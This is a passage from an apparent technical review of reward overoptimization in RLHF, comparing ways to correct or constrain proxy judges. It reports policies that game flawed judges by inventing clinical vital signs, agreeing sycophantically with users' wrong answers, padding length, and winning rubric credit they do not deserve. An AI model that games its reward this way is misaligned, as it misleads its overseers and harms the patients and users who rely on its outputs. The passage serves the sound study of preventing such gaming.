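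After 32 updates, the choice of labels made no difference. After 128 updates, the quality gap was 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. The gap in invented vital signs is much less certain, with an interval from 5 to 41 percentage points, because one of the three repetitions produced 26 of the 38 affected notes.

Envelope labels prevented the damage from training, but the final quality of 0.658 was barely above the untrained model's 0.651. Training did have an effect, since the notes scored slightly higher on the original judge's measure of completeness, but the true reward barely changed.

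A rough calculation shows why eight notes could be enough. In one repetition, the researchers also trained against the uncorrected judge for 64 updates, and 15 of 64 notes from the resulting policy had three or more invented vital signs. If the share were similar on the labeled conversations, eight notes from that policy would have an 88% chance of including at least one such note, compared with 12% for eight notes from the base policy.

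One of the envelope notes came from a visit in which the doctor said only that the vital signs looked "completely normal". The note recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72, and three other measurements. The original judge had given the note a perfect score.

In the published rubrics from one repetition, the two corrections differed fairly subtly. The rubric based on base-policy notes also included a warning against inventing vital signs. But it generally capped a section containing a false claim at 1 point out of 2, while a note without vital signs got 0 for that section, so inventing them could still raise the score. The rubric based on envelope notes gave 0 to any fabricated set of numbers. Seeing an error at all may therefore matter less than seeing enough examples of it to penalize it properly.

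Training used only 32 pairs of notes, all from the base policy, so very few of the notes would have contained several invented vital signs. The rise to 19.8% therefore probably came from the model generalizing a preference for fuller notes, not from the exact reweighting that the theory assumes.

GPT-5.6 Terra, which stood in for physicians, was instructed never to reward invented vital-sign values. This standard is reasonable, but it makes the experiment sensitive to this failure. The researchers did the work at Abridge AI, which makes software for writing clinical notes, so an independent replication with physicians would be valuable.

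They replicated the result themselves in a single run, with older and larger models and Claude Opus 4.8 as the reference. Training against the uncorrected judge raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 0.8% to 22.1%. The share was 17.4% with base-policy labels and 0.2% with envelope labels. After training with envelope labels, about 65% of notes still contained some substantive fabrication, compared with 72% before training.

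### Sycophancy with a judge designed to flatter

The second experiment isolates the effect of label placement more cleanly because it involves no rubric editing or training. Qwen3.8-27B answered 58 trivia questions after a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. It could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, so the researchers read its probabilities directly and computed the exponential tilt at β = 4 exactly. The judge was the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer with the true score.

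The model started with an error rate of 3.1%, and optimization against the uncorrected judge raised it to 37.7%. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the base policy, the error rate was still 33.5%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope, half of which were wrong, the error rate was 2.1%. Labeling every answer at least once took an average of 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base policy.

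The researchers built the judge's bias and gave the model facts that made its errors rare, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary judges. The correction also had to find each wrong answer separately. The 256 labels were more than four per question, and the number required grew in proportion to the number of questions. A developer with 50,000 prompts couldn't label at that rate without a correction that carries over between prompts.

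### Labeling the judge-optimized policy's responses

Envelope sampling starts from π_j, so a simpler method is to label π_j's responses directly. Dandapanthula and colleagues compared the two in an appendix, and the simpler method did at least as well in the clinical task. After 64 updates, 1 of its 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for base-policy labels. Its quality was 0.680, compared with 0.666 for the envelope, a difference within the noise. Its notes also had about one fewer unsupported claim on average, which was a significant difference.

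The similarity is unsurprising, because the envelope in that experiment was nearly the same as π_j. A whole note has an extremely small probability, so the sampler's chance of keeping it is close to 1/(1 + s·e^(βS)). The researchers tuned S for the sampler to keep about 80% of notes. It mostly discarded the notes that π_j was most likely to write, and 17 of the 24 notes each method labeled were the same. The clinical results are evidence for labeling responses that optimization favors, but not for the envelope's extra step.

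In the sycophancy task with 256 labels, the envelope had 2.1% error and labels on π_j's answers had 4.8%. Both did far better than base-policy labels.

The extra step matters when the judge overrates several kinds of bad responses to different degrees. In one simulation, the judge gave four rare bad responses scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, the judge-optimized policy gave the highest-scored one more than 99% of the time, so nearly all the labels on its samples went to that response. Regret stayed above 3.4 even with 64 of these labels, while the envelope brought it below 0.2.

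The simulation also suggests what repeating the process would do. Once the first bad response is scored correctly, the tilt gives the second about 96% of the probability, and once the second is corrected, the third gets about half. Each round reveals an error that the previous error hid, so a few rounds of labels on π_j could replace the envelope, but each round would take another training run.

### Repeated rounds of current-policy labels

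Developers commonly run reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in rounds, a practice called *iterated RLHF*. In each round, they label pairs of responses from the latest policy, retrain the reward model and optimize again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds with a known true reward. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied 1,000 preference labels per round. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

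One set of experiments varied what carries over from one round of labeling and policy optimization to the next. The new reward model can learn from only the newest labels, the labels from all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. The policy can start from the base policy, the previous round's policy, or a mixture of the two. Pooling all the labels and restarting from the base policy worked best. In the first round, true reward fell below its starting value once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive for every way of combining labels.

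Part of the benefit of pooling comes from having more labels, since the last reward model trains on 4,000 instead of 1,000. But even a reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 labels did much better than the first-round model, which trained on 1,000 labels of the base policy's responses. This is decent evidence that it matters which responses get labeled. Wolf and colleagues didn't test the most relevant alternative, which is to collect all 4,000 labels on the base policy's responses at once.

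When training continued from the previous policy, a policy that had overoptimized twice never recovered, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its responses had also become much less varied, so it produced few better ones for training to reinforce. Restarting the policy while pooling the labels probably works because it discards the bad behaviors but keeps labeled examples of them.

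Gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted in 2022 also imply diminishing returns, since the predicted gain from k rounds grows with log k. The small models are a limitation, although doubling the size of the reward model improved nearly every method.

### Checking the responses that the proxy rates highest

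A developer can also collect new labels during a training run and use them only on the current policy's highest-scoring responses. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their policy, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to how a small language model is trained. Finding a proposal's true reward requires training a model with that change and measuring the improvement, which can take 45 GPU-hours. They estimated that measuring every proposal in a typical reinforcement learning run would cost over $16 million.

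Their proxy is another language model, GPT-6 Sol, which predicts a proposal's improvement after reading the results of real experiments. It started with 100 results. The researchers paused training three times, tested the current policy's top-rated proposals for real, and added the results to what GPT-6 Sol reads. The correction requires no retraining of the proxy. They compared three ways of spending 200 real experiments:

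| The 100 experiments beyond the initial 100 | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Random proposals from a prepared set, before training | 14.76 |
| Random proposals from the current policy, during training | 10.84 |
| Top-rated proposals from the current policy, during training | 17.06 |

*Improvement on new tasks with ordinary (autoregressive) language models, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.*

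Random checks on the current policy did worse than extra experiments before training, so labels from the current policy are not always better. Lin and colleagues suggest that random checks can miss the overrated proposals that training is about to reinforce, or add misleading results. The winning method did better than prepared proposals in 70% of the test situations and worse in most of the rest, so the comparison is closer than the gap suggests.

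The researchers also measured how accurately the proxy ranked pairs of the policy's proposals. Without new results, its accuracy fell from 0.72 early in training to 0.37 at the end, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. With checks of the top-rated proposals, it was still 0.61 at the end. To rule out a difference in the difficulty of the two policies' proposals, the researchers also scored the proposals from the version with checks using only the initial 100 results. Accuracy on these same proposals was 0.46, compared with 0.61 when the proxy used the new results.

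For example, the initial proxy predicted that a certain change to the training algorithm would help one family of models, but it made them worse. In the run without new results, the change's share of the proposals for that family grew from 30% to 79%. In the other run, the first round of checks included the change, and its share fell to 8%.

In this experiment, Lin and colleagues continued training from the current policy instead of restarting, an approach that had failed for Wolf and colleagues. They made their corrections early, after steps 16, 40 and 64 of 96, when the policy had probably not yet collapsed onto the proxy's errors. They also measured the true reward exactly instead of using a larger model's opinion as a stand-in.

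### Reweighting the labels a developer already has

Collecting new labels may be unnecessary if the old ones can represent the new policy. Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model several times during training on the original labels, giving each comparison the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_1)\,\pi_0(y_2)},$$

the product of the density ratios of its two responses. With unlimited labels, the weighted fit gives the best reward model for the new policy, even if the model's form is wrong. It addresses the problem of a straight line that fits 200-word answers but not longer ones. The researchers report better policies than standard methods achieve on a summarization task and a chatbot task.

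The difficulty is the number of labels. Their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so keeping its sampling-error term constant takes a number of labels proportional to the square of that weight. In the length example, the base policy's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose a developer wants to estimate an average for a policy whose answers are longer but vary as much. As a rule of thumb, the reweighted labels have to outnumber fresh ones by a factor equal to the average squared weight:

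| Average length under the new policy | Old labels needed to replace one fresh label |
|---|---|
| 250 words | 2.7 |
| 300 words | 55 |
| 400 words | 8.9 million |

These figures are for labels on single responses. For comparisons, the two ratios multiply, so the factors are squared.

Reweighting cannot help with a kind of response that has no labels. Ackermann and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible response some probability, so the weights always exist in theory. But a weight can only multiply an example that is in the data. If 50 base-policy labels in the running example happen to include no bad response, every label gets the same weight of 0.38, and the refitted reward model is identical to the old one. A developer who saw these equal weights might wrongly conclude that coverage was good.

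Ackermann and colleagues' method is useful for small policy changes. They mention that raising the weights to a power below 1 makes them less extreme, which reduces noise but no longer fully corrects for the shift.

### Corrections without true labels on the policy's responses

Two other methods try to improve the proxy in the regions the policy is moving into, without collecting true labels there. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the reward model learns from the current policy's responses but grades them itself. For each prompt, it estimates the average reward of the policy's responses. It treats responses clearly above that average as good examples and those clearly below as bad ones, then trains to separate the two groups further. The method, SAVE, raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Training a new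 policy against the improved model raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.7% to 54.2%, according to an automated judge.

These gains are real but small, and they may not extend to systematic errors. If the reward model overrates invented vital signs, notes that contain them will score above average and SAVE will treat them as good examples. The policy's responses contain examples of the reward model's errors, but only an outside label can identify them as errors. The benchmarks also use fixed pairs of responses, so they don't measure errors on what the optimized policy writes.

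*Chasing the Tail* uses responses from stronger models instead. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 compares two strong answers, such as two from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adds rubric criteria that distinguish them. The procedure then scores all the candidate answers with the new rubric and repeats the comparison with the top two. For one medical prompt, two answers tied until the rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

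After four rounds, the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on about 48% to 49% of pairs of good answers, up from 40.3%. Ties counted as errors, so these figures aren't comparable with random guessing. On medical questions, a policy trained on the best set of refined rubrics won 34.4% of comparisons with a strong reference model, up from 21.7% with the initial rubrics. In longer runs, quality still declined eventually, but much later.

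GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The improvement was smaller on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, where the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

The paper's theory explains why good answers deserve the most attention, but it assumes that a proxy that misranks the worst responses still scores them all below the better ones. That assumption fails in the running clinical example, where the judge errs only on the worst 3% of responses but scores them highest, so optimization finds them. The most important region is therefore the one the proxy scores highest, which may contain the best responses, the worst, or both. Strong models' answers are good examples of the best responses, but they are less likely to include the mistakes that the judge rewards and a small policy therefore learns.

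### Labels and training runs

The experiments used different tasks and budgets, so the table compares what each method requires and not how well it works.

| Method | True labels in the experiment | Training beyond one run per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Base-policy labels | 8 notes | None |
| Labels on the judge-optimized policy | 8 notes | One extra policy run |
| Envelope sampling | 8 notes | One extra policy run, plus rejected samples |
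| Iterated RLHF | 4,000 comparisons | Three extra policy runs and three extra reward models |
| Top-rated checks | 200 experiments | None, but training pauses for each round of checks |
| Reweighting | No new labels | Repeated refits of the reward model |
| SAVE | No new labels | Reward model updates at every step |
| Rubrics from strong answers | None from people | None, but many calls to a strong model |

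For eight physician-labeled notes, an extra training run may cost more than the labels, but it is still well worth running if it changes which errors the physicians see. At 30 minutes per comparison, the rate from the *ProMedical* project, the 4,000 comparisons in four rounds of iterated RLHF would take 2,000 hours of physicians' time, and the extra training runs would be a much smaller share of the total cost.

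When each true label is expensive, checking the proposals that the proxy rates highest seems to be the best value. Lin and colleagues spent about $40,000 on the 200 experiments and the proxy's predictions. Between steps 40 and 96 of training, the proxy scored more than 14,000 proposals, and 69 new experiments were enough to keep it useful.

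## Experiments on limiting how far the policy moves

A developer can keep the policy near the labeled data instead of collecting new labels in the regions it moves into. Some methods limit how far training may move the policy from the base policy, and others lower the reward for responses unlike the labeled ones. Each method assumes something about where the proxy errs, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

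### The KL penalty and early stopping

Using a KL penalty assumes that a proxy becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the base policy in any direction. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies with penalties of different strengths. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but didn't measurably raise the gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was error. Stopping an unpenalized run early would have worked as well.

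The researchers warned that this result might depend on the training settings, and later accounts differ. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert writes that a stronger penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though training may take longer to reach that divergence.

A strong enough penalty can prevent a collapse, but it can also limit the policy's gains. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained policies against a single small reward model that had learned from comparisons, 25% of which were mislabeled. They needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and this noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

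A KL limit also does little to limit errors that the base policy already makes fairly often. In the running example, where 3% of the base policy's responses are bad and the judge overrates them, a KL budget of only 0.1 lets the bad share reach 13%.

### How the useful distance depends on the number of labels

Aouad and colleagues derive how far a policy can usefully move when its proxy has learned from M comparisons. They imagine a large set of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Whoever picks the pairs to compare doesn't know the rewards, and the policy's KL divergence from the base policy can't exceed K. Then no way of using the labels can raise the average true reward by more than

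$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

K in this formula is the KL budget. For any quantity f, a policy at KL divergence K from the base policy has an average f of at most K plus the logarithm of the base policy's average of e^f. Setting f = t(reward − mean), where the mean is taken under the base policy, shows that the average reward rises by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The smallest of these bounds is σ√(2K).

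The other term comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. On average, the highest of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2pM) above the mean.

For large K and M, a policy can come within a factor of √2 of the bound. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses reveals their full ranking, and the policy can then pick the best of up to e^K of them.

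The KL budget should therefore grow like log(pM), so collecting ten times as many labels raises it by only ln 10, about 2.3. For best-of-N, this means sampling ten times as many responses. If p is 0.01, the gain can't exceed 3.26σ with 10,000 comparisons or 3.90σ with 100,000, so the limit rises by 20%. At 30 minutes per comparison, the extra 90,000 comparisons would take a physician about 22 years of full-time work. Doubling the 3.26σ limit would take about 80 billion comparisons.

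To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak, and about 95% to 96% when noise changed a third of the labels. Reweighting the samples by the exponential tilt gave similar results.

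This is strong evidence that the benefit of extra labels grows very slowly. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to √M explained only 80% of the variation. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, since log M without the square root fits almost as well (99.0% against 99.2% for the smallest proxy). The fits also describe the peak's height, not the KL divergence where it occurs, so the advice on choosing K is still mostly a prediction. The researchers didn't train any policies or use human labels.

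The theory also leaves out the kind of error that causes overoptimization. Its best proxy is the average true reward given the labels, and optimizing that proxy harder never lowers the true reward. The law therefore predicts that the true reward levels off, whereas in experiments it often falls. The law doesn't apply to a judge whose bias comes from its rubric.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes a softer version of best-of-N, which picks one of N samples with probability proportional to e^(β × score). When the proxy is imperfect, a larger β raises the reward the method could reach but also increases the damage from the proxy's errors, so an intermediate β is best for any given N.

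### Penalizing tokens that the labeled data don't support

A KL limit is centered on the base policy, although the labels may cover a different region. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to model the labeled region directly. They add a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in the responses it was trained on. If the policy chooses a token that has no probability there, training gives that choice the lowest possible value. All other tokens keep their usual values. (A language model gives every token some probability, so in practice the rule needs a cutoff.)

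The method assumes that the proxy is reliable on responses made only of supported tokens. The researchers tested this on responses produced during training. The proxy's preferences matched the gold model's on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes. With their method, the gold reward rose throughout training for all three, while most of the five alternatives overoptimized. The method also continued to work at KL divergences where a KL penalty had failed. Another alternative, which capped the proxy reward, held it near the cap, but the gold reward kept changing, so a developer can't rely on the proxy reward alone to decide when to stop.

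These results show that the method prevents responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, but not that it helps with biases inside the labeled region. A note with an invented blood pressure of 120/80 consists of ordinary tokens, and so does a padded answer. Support is also a yes-or-no property, while the theory of coverage depends on how often a kind of response appears in the labels. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model and that prompts unlike the labeled ones may need separate treatment.

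### Answers with very few comparisons

Staying close to the base policy can fail even when the labels are unbiased. Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study DPO and similar methods when the comparisons may come from other models. A poor answer that appears in very few comparisons can look good by chance, and training then favors it. A good answer can likewise look bad, and training then damages a model that already gave it. Under the standard model of preferences, an answer that scores one point lower than another still wins a single comparison 27% of the time.

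They prove that both failures can happen with only three possible answers. In their example of the first, more than half of the data covers the best answer, and a single comparison favors a poor one. With at least 10% probability, DPO loses more than 0.15 of reward on a scale from 0 to 1, no matter how strong its KL penalty is. In their example of the second, the starting model is already optimal, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1. A method with a chi-squared penalty also fails in both examples, at least for some penalty strengths. Earlier guarantees for that method assume that the comparisons come from the base policy, which isn't true in these examples.

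The researchers' own method, POWER-DL, drops the KL penalty and trains against the least favorable reward that still fits the comparisons. It also gradually replaces the label of a rarely compared pair with the model's own preference, so that the pair stops affecting training. POWER-DL is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover. In four settings with 8-billion-parameter models, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 4.5 to 13 points higher than DPO's.

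The largest gain came in a setting where the starting model differed most from the models that wrote the labeled answers, which fits the theory. But the results are automated win rates at the end of training. They show that POWER-DL is a better training method, but not how much of the gain comes from avoiding overrated answers.

### Ensembles and shared errors

Pessimistic methods need a measure of the proxy's uncertainty, usually how much several reward models disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus λ times the variance.

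With 25% wrong labels, neither pessimistic rule overoptimized in best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, but the plain average did. Ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to 75% over single reward models. In PPO training, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a KL penalty of 0.01, one-twentieth of what a single reward model needed.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found ensembles less reliable when the labels came from people. They trained 25 reward models for each task from five separately pretrained language models. The models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining picked different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. On a summarization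 task, summaries chosen by the separately pretrained ensembles beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for shared pretraining and 85% for a single reward model.

The policies still learned to exploit errors that all the ensemble's members shared. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were lists, compared with about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, where the reward was factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers.

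The members agree on such errors because they learned from the same labels. If raters chose longer summaries slightly more often, every member learns to reward length, and the random seed changes only how strongly. Suppose the members add an average of 0.5 points for each standard deviation of length, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between members. Taking the lowest of five scores reduces this bonus only to about 0.44. Subtracting the variance with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-N, lets the reward keep rising with length until an answer is 200 standard deviations longer than average. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

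Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula. They suppose that an adversary can make the reward worse than the ensemble suggests but pays a KL cost for doing so. If the adversary's cost has the same weight as the policy's KL penalty, the reward to optimize is

$$-\tfrac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta r}\right],$$

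where the average is over the possible values of the reward r. Under weak optimization pressure this is the average score, and under very strong pressure it is the lowest. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with variance σ², it is the average minus βσ²/2, so developers should be more pessimistic when they optimize harder.

The same paper shows that without an adversary, a Bayesian treatment adds βσ²/2 instead of subtracting it. Uncertainty therefore justifies pessimism only if we also assume that optimization will push toward the proxy's errors. Hahami and colleagues stress that the correction helps only if the measured variance tracks real error. With five ensemble members, the variance estimate is off by about 71%.

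Other recent work builds pessimism into different training methods. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) computes the reward implied by each of several DPO policies and uses the lowest. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty with an ensemble or by prompting a language model. Hahami and colleagues also cite a method that sends uncertain cases to a stronger judge. The judge adds outside information, but errors on which all the reward models confidently agree would never reach it.

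### Limiting the states a policy visits

In tasks with many steps, a policy can stay close to the base policy at every step and still reach very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes nearly the same choices as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost any penalty based only on the policy's choices fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

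They instead penalize the divergence between the two policies' distributions of visited states and actions. Because this divergence has no simple formula, they train a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart and estimate the divergence from its output. Like their earlier bound, the method assumes only that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behavior.

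| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not run |

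*Median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Each penalty has the strength that gave the highest true reward.*

Every penalty avoided the collapse, but penalizing changes in actions brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and insulin simulators. Limiting actions and limiting visited states are the same for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because nothing happens after the reply. The chatbot row therefore compares only chi-squared with KL, and the difference is within the noise. Limits on visited states should matter more for language-model agents that take many steps. The table somewhat overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because their strengths were chosen using the true reward, which a developer may not be able to measure.

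Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter guarantee than the one by Laidlaw and colleagues. With c as the correlation and both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy,

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;c\cdot\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-(\text{proxy gain})^2}.$$

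The guaranteed gain improves most, in proportion, when the policy moves only a little. For the earlier judge that scores quality plus half of length, at a KL divergence of 0.5, the guaranteed gain in quality rises from 0.60 to 0.67, while the actual gain is 0.94. But both guarantees drop to zero at a KL divergence of about 1.8. In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case rewards than the earlier one. This was the most favorable comparison because the method optimizes worst-case reward, but its average rewards were also higher and more stable over a large range of correlations.

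### What staying close costs

The correlation doesn't constrain the reward for behavior the base policy never shows, so the worst-case reward for that behavior can be arbitrarily low. The method therefore keeps the policy away from such behavior even when it would be excellent. The other limits have similar drawbacks. A policy restricted to supported tokens can't find a good answer that needs an unsupported token, and a pessimistic ensemble penalizes a new kind of answer if the ensemble's members disagree about it.

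A KL limit restricts rare answers much more than common mistakes. In the running example, raising the share of bad responses from 3% to 63% takes a KL divergence of about 1.55. The same divergence would let a policy raise the probability of an excellent answer from one in a million to only 14%.

The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues give a rough measure of how much improvement is lost by limiting how far the policy moves. In the traffic and insulin simulators, the penalty on visited states and actions achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the best of six penalties achieved about a fifth. Part of that shortfall probably comes from the proxy, which leaves out the political cost of some decisions.

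*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that some recent large training runs have dropped the KL penalty entirely. The developers of one run argue that a model can move far from its starting point if this improves its reasoning. Another run used rule-based rewards, so it had less need for a penalty than a run with a learned reward model. The paper calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage a flawed proxy can do without fixing the proxy, and recommends correcting the reward instead.

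Eisenstein and colleagues found that a KL penalty works well with an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models. At a given KL divergence, the ensemble gave a better reward than a single reward model did.

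## Training against real judges, checked by people and independent judges

In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues knew the judge's bias because they had planted it. With an ordinary judge or reward model, researchers instead score the responses again, with stronger judges or people, and look for the point where the two scores diverge.

### How much of the early gains was length

In a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, longer answers accounted for most of the reward gained on two of the three datasets. Ordinary training also improved the models no more than rewarding length alone did. Simulated annotators preferred the ordinarily trained models to the starting models 58%, 58% and 63% of the time on the three datasets, within two points of the result for length alone in each case.

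The reward models had learned to reward length from weak evidence. The longer answer was preferred in only 56% to 63% of the labeled pairs, but among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward score was 0.55 to 0.72. The models had low confidence on most of their training pairs. Their most confident predictions, including most of the confidently wrong ones, favored the longer answer.

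No remedy worked on all three datasets. A length penalty kept PPO from raising the reward at all on two of them. Balancing the labeled pairs by length barely changed the correlation with length on the conversation dataset (0.62, down from 0.67) and left the WebGPT reward model only 52.6% accurate. On the technical questions, though, balancing gave answers that were shorter than before training and beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time.

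### A training judge checked by a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions using a single training judge. For each question, the training judge decided which weighted criteria on a list the answer met. To check its decisions, a panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers against the same criteria, but had no influence on training.

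For each subject, the researchers trained one policy against GPT-4o-mini and another against a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they collected the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

| Subject and training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate | Growth in answer length |
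|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, cheap | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1 times |
| Medical, stronger | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend | 2.8 times |
| Science, cheap | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4 times |
| Science, stronger | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend | 1.6 times |

With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended at 0.36, so the policy kept most of its gain on the rubric. HealthBench scores, which a different model assigned, also peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of their gain by step 450. (The paper reports 25%, but its scores work out to 19%.) With the stronger judge, HealthBench scores rose until step 350 and then held nearly steady.

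The exploitation rate is hard to interpret. The policy writes a new answer at each check, so an error-prone judge will credit some new criteria by mistake even if the policy isn't changing. The rate can also rise because real improvements run out while these mistakes continue. The training reward kept climbing after the panel's score stopped rising, which is better evidence of exploitation because mistakes at a constant rate wouldn't cause it.

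Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, earned higher panel scores, but their exploitation rate still rose by about 25 points.

The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited a point that the answer implied but never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of a general weakness in grading by rubric. GPT-5.4, a panel member, wrote the error descriptions that the researchers sorted, so the similarity may partly reflect how it describes errors.

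### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three strong judges at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and measured how probable the policy would find the same answers without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is

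$$\Delta=\text{average of}\;\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]$$

per token, where x is the question and y an answer written with the rubric in view. On average the gap is negative, and its size estimates the KL divergence between the two ways of answering. It shrinks toward zero as the policy learns to answer unprompted the way it would if it could see the rubric.

This is a sensible target because the policy does far better when it can read the rubric. Even before training, it scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions when given the rubric, twice the best score it reached without the rubric by training against the cheap judge.

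In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. It came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run. In the medical runs with the cheap judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel score at any policy size, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

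The gap only measures departures from the rubric. If the rubric leaves out something important, the gap may keep shrinking while the answers get worse.

### When the rubric is the problem

This happened with the stronger training judge. The panel's three models compared pairs of medical answers, one from the trained policy and one from the original model before training. They preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of the 500 questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

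The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by about one point, and by more in the runs with the cheap judge (2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science).

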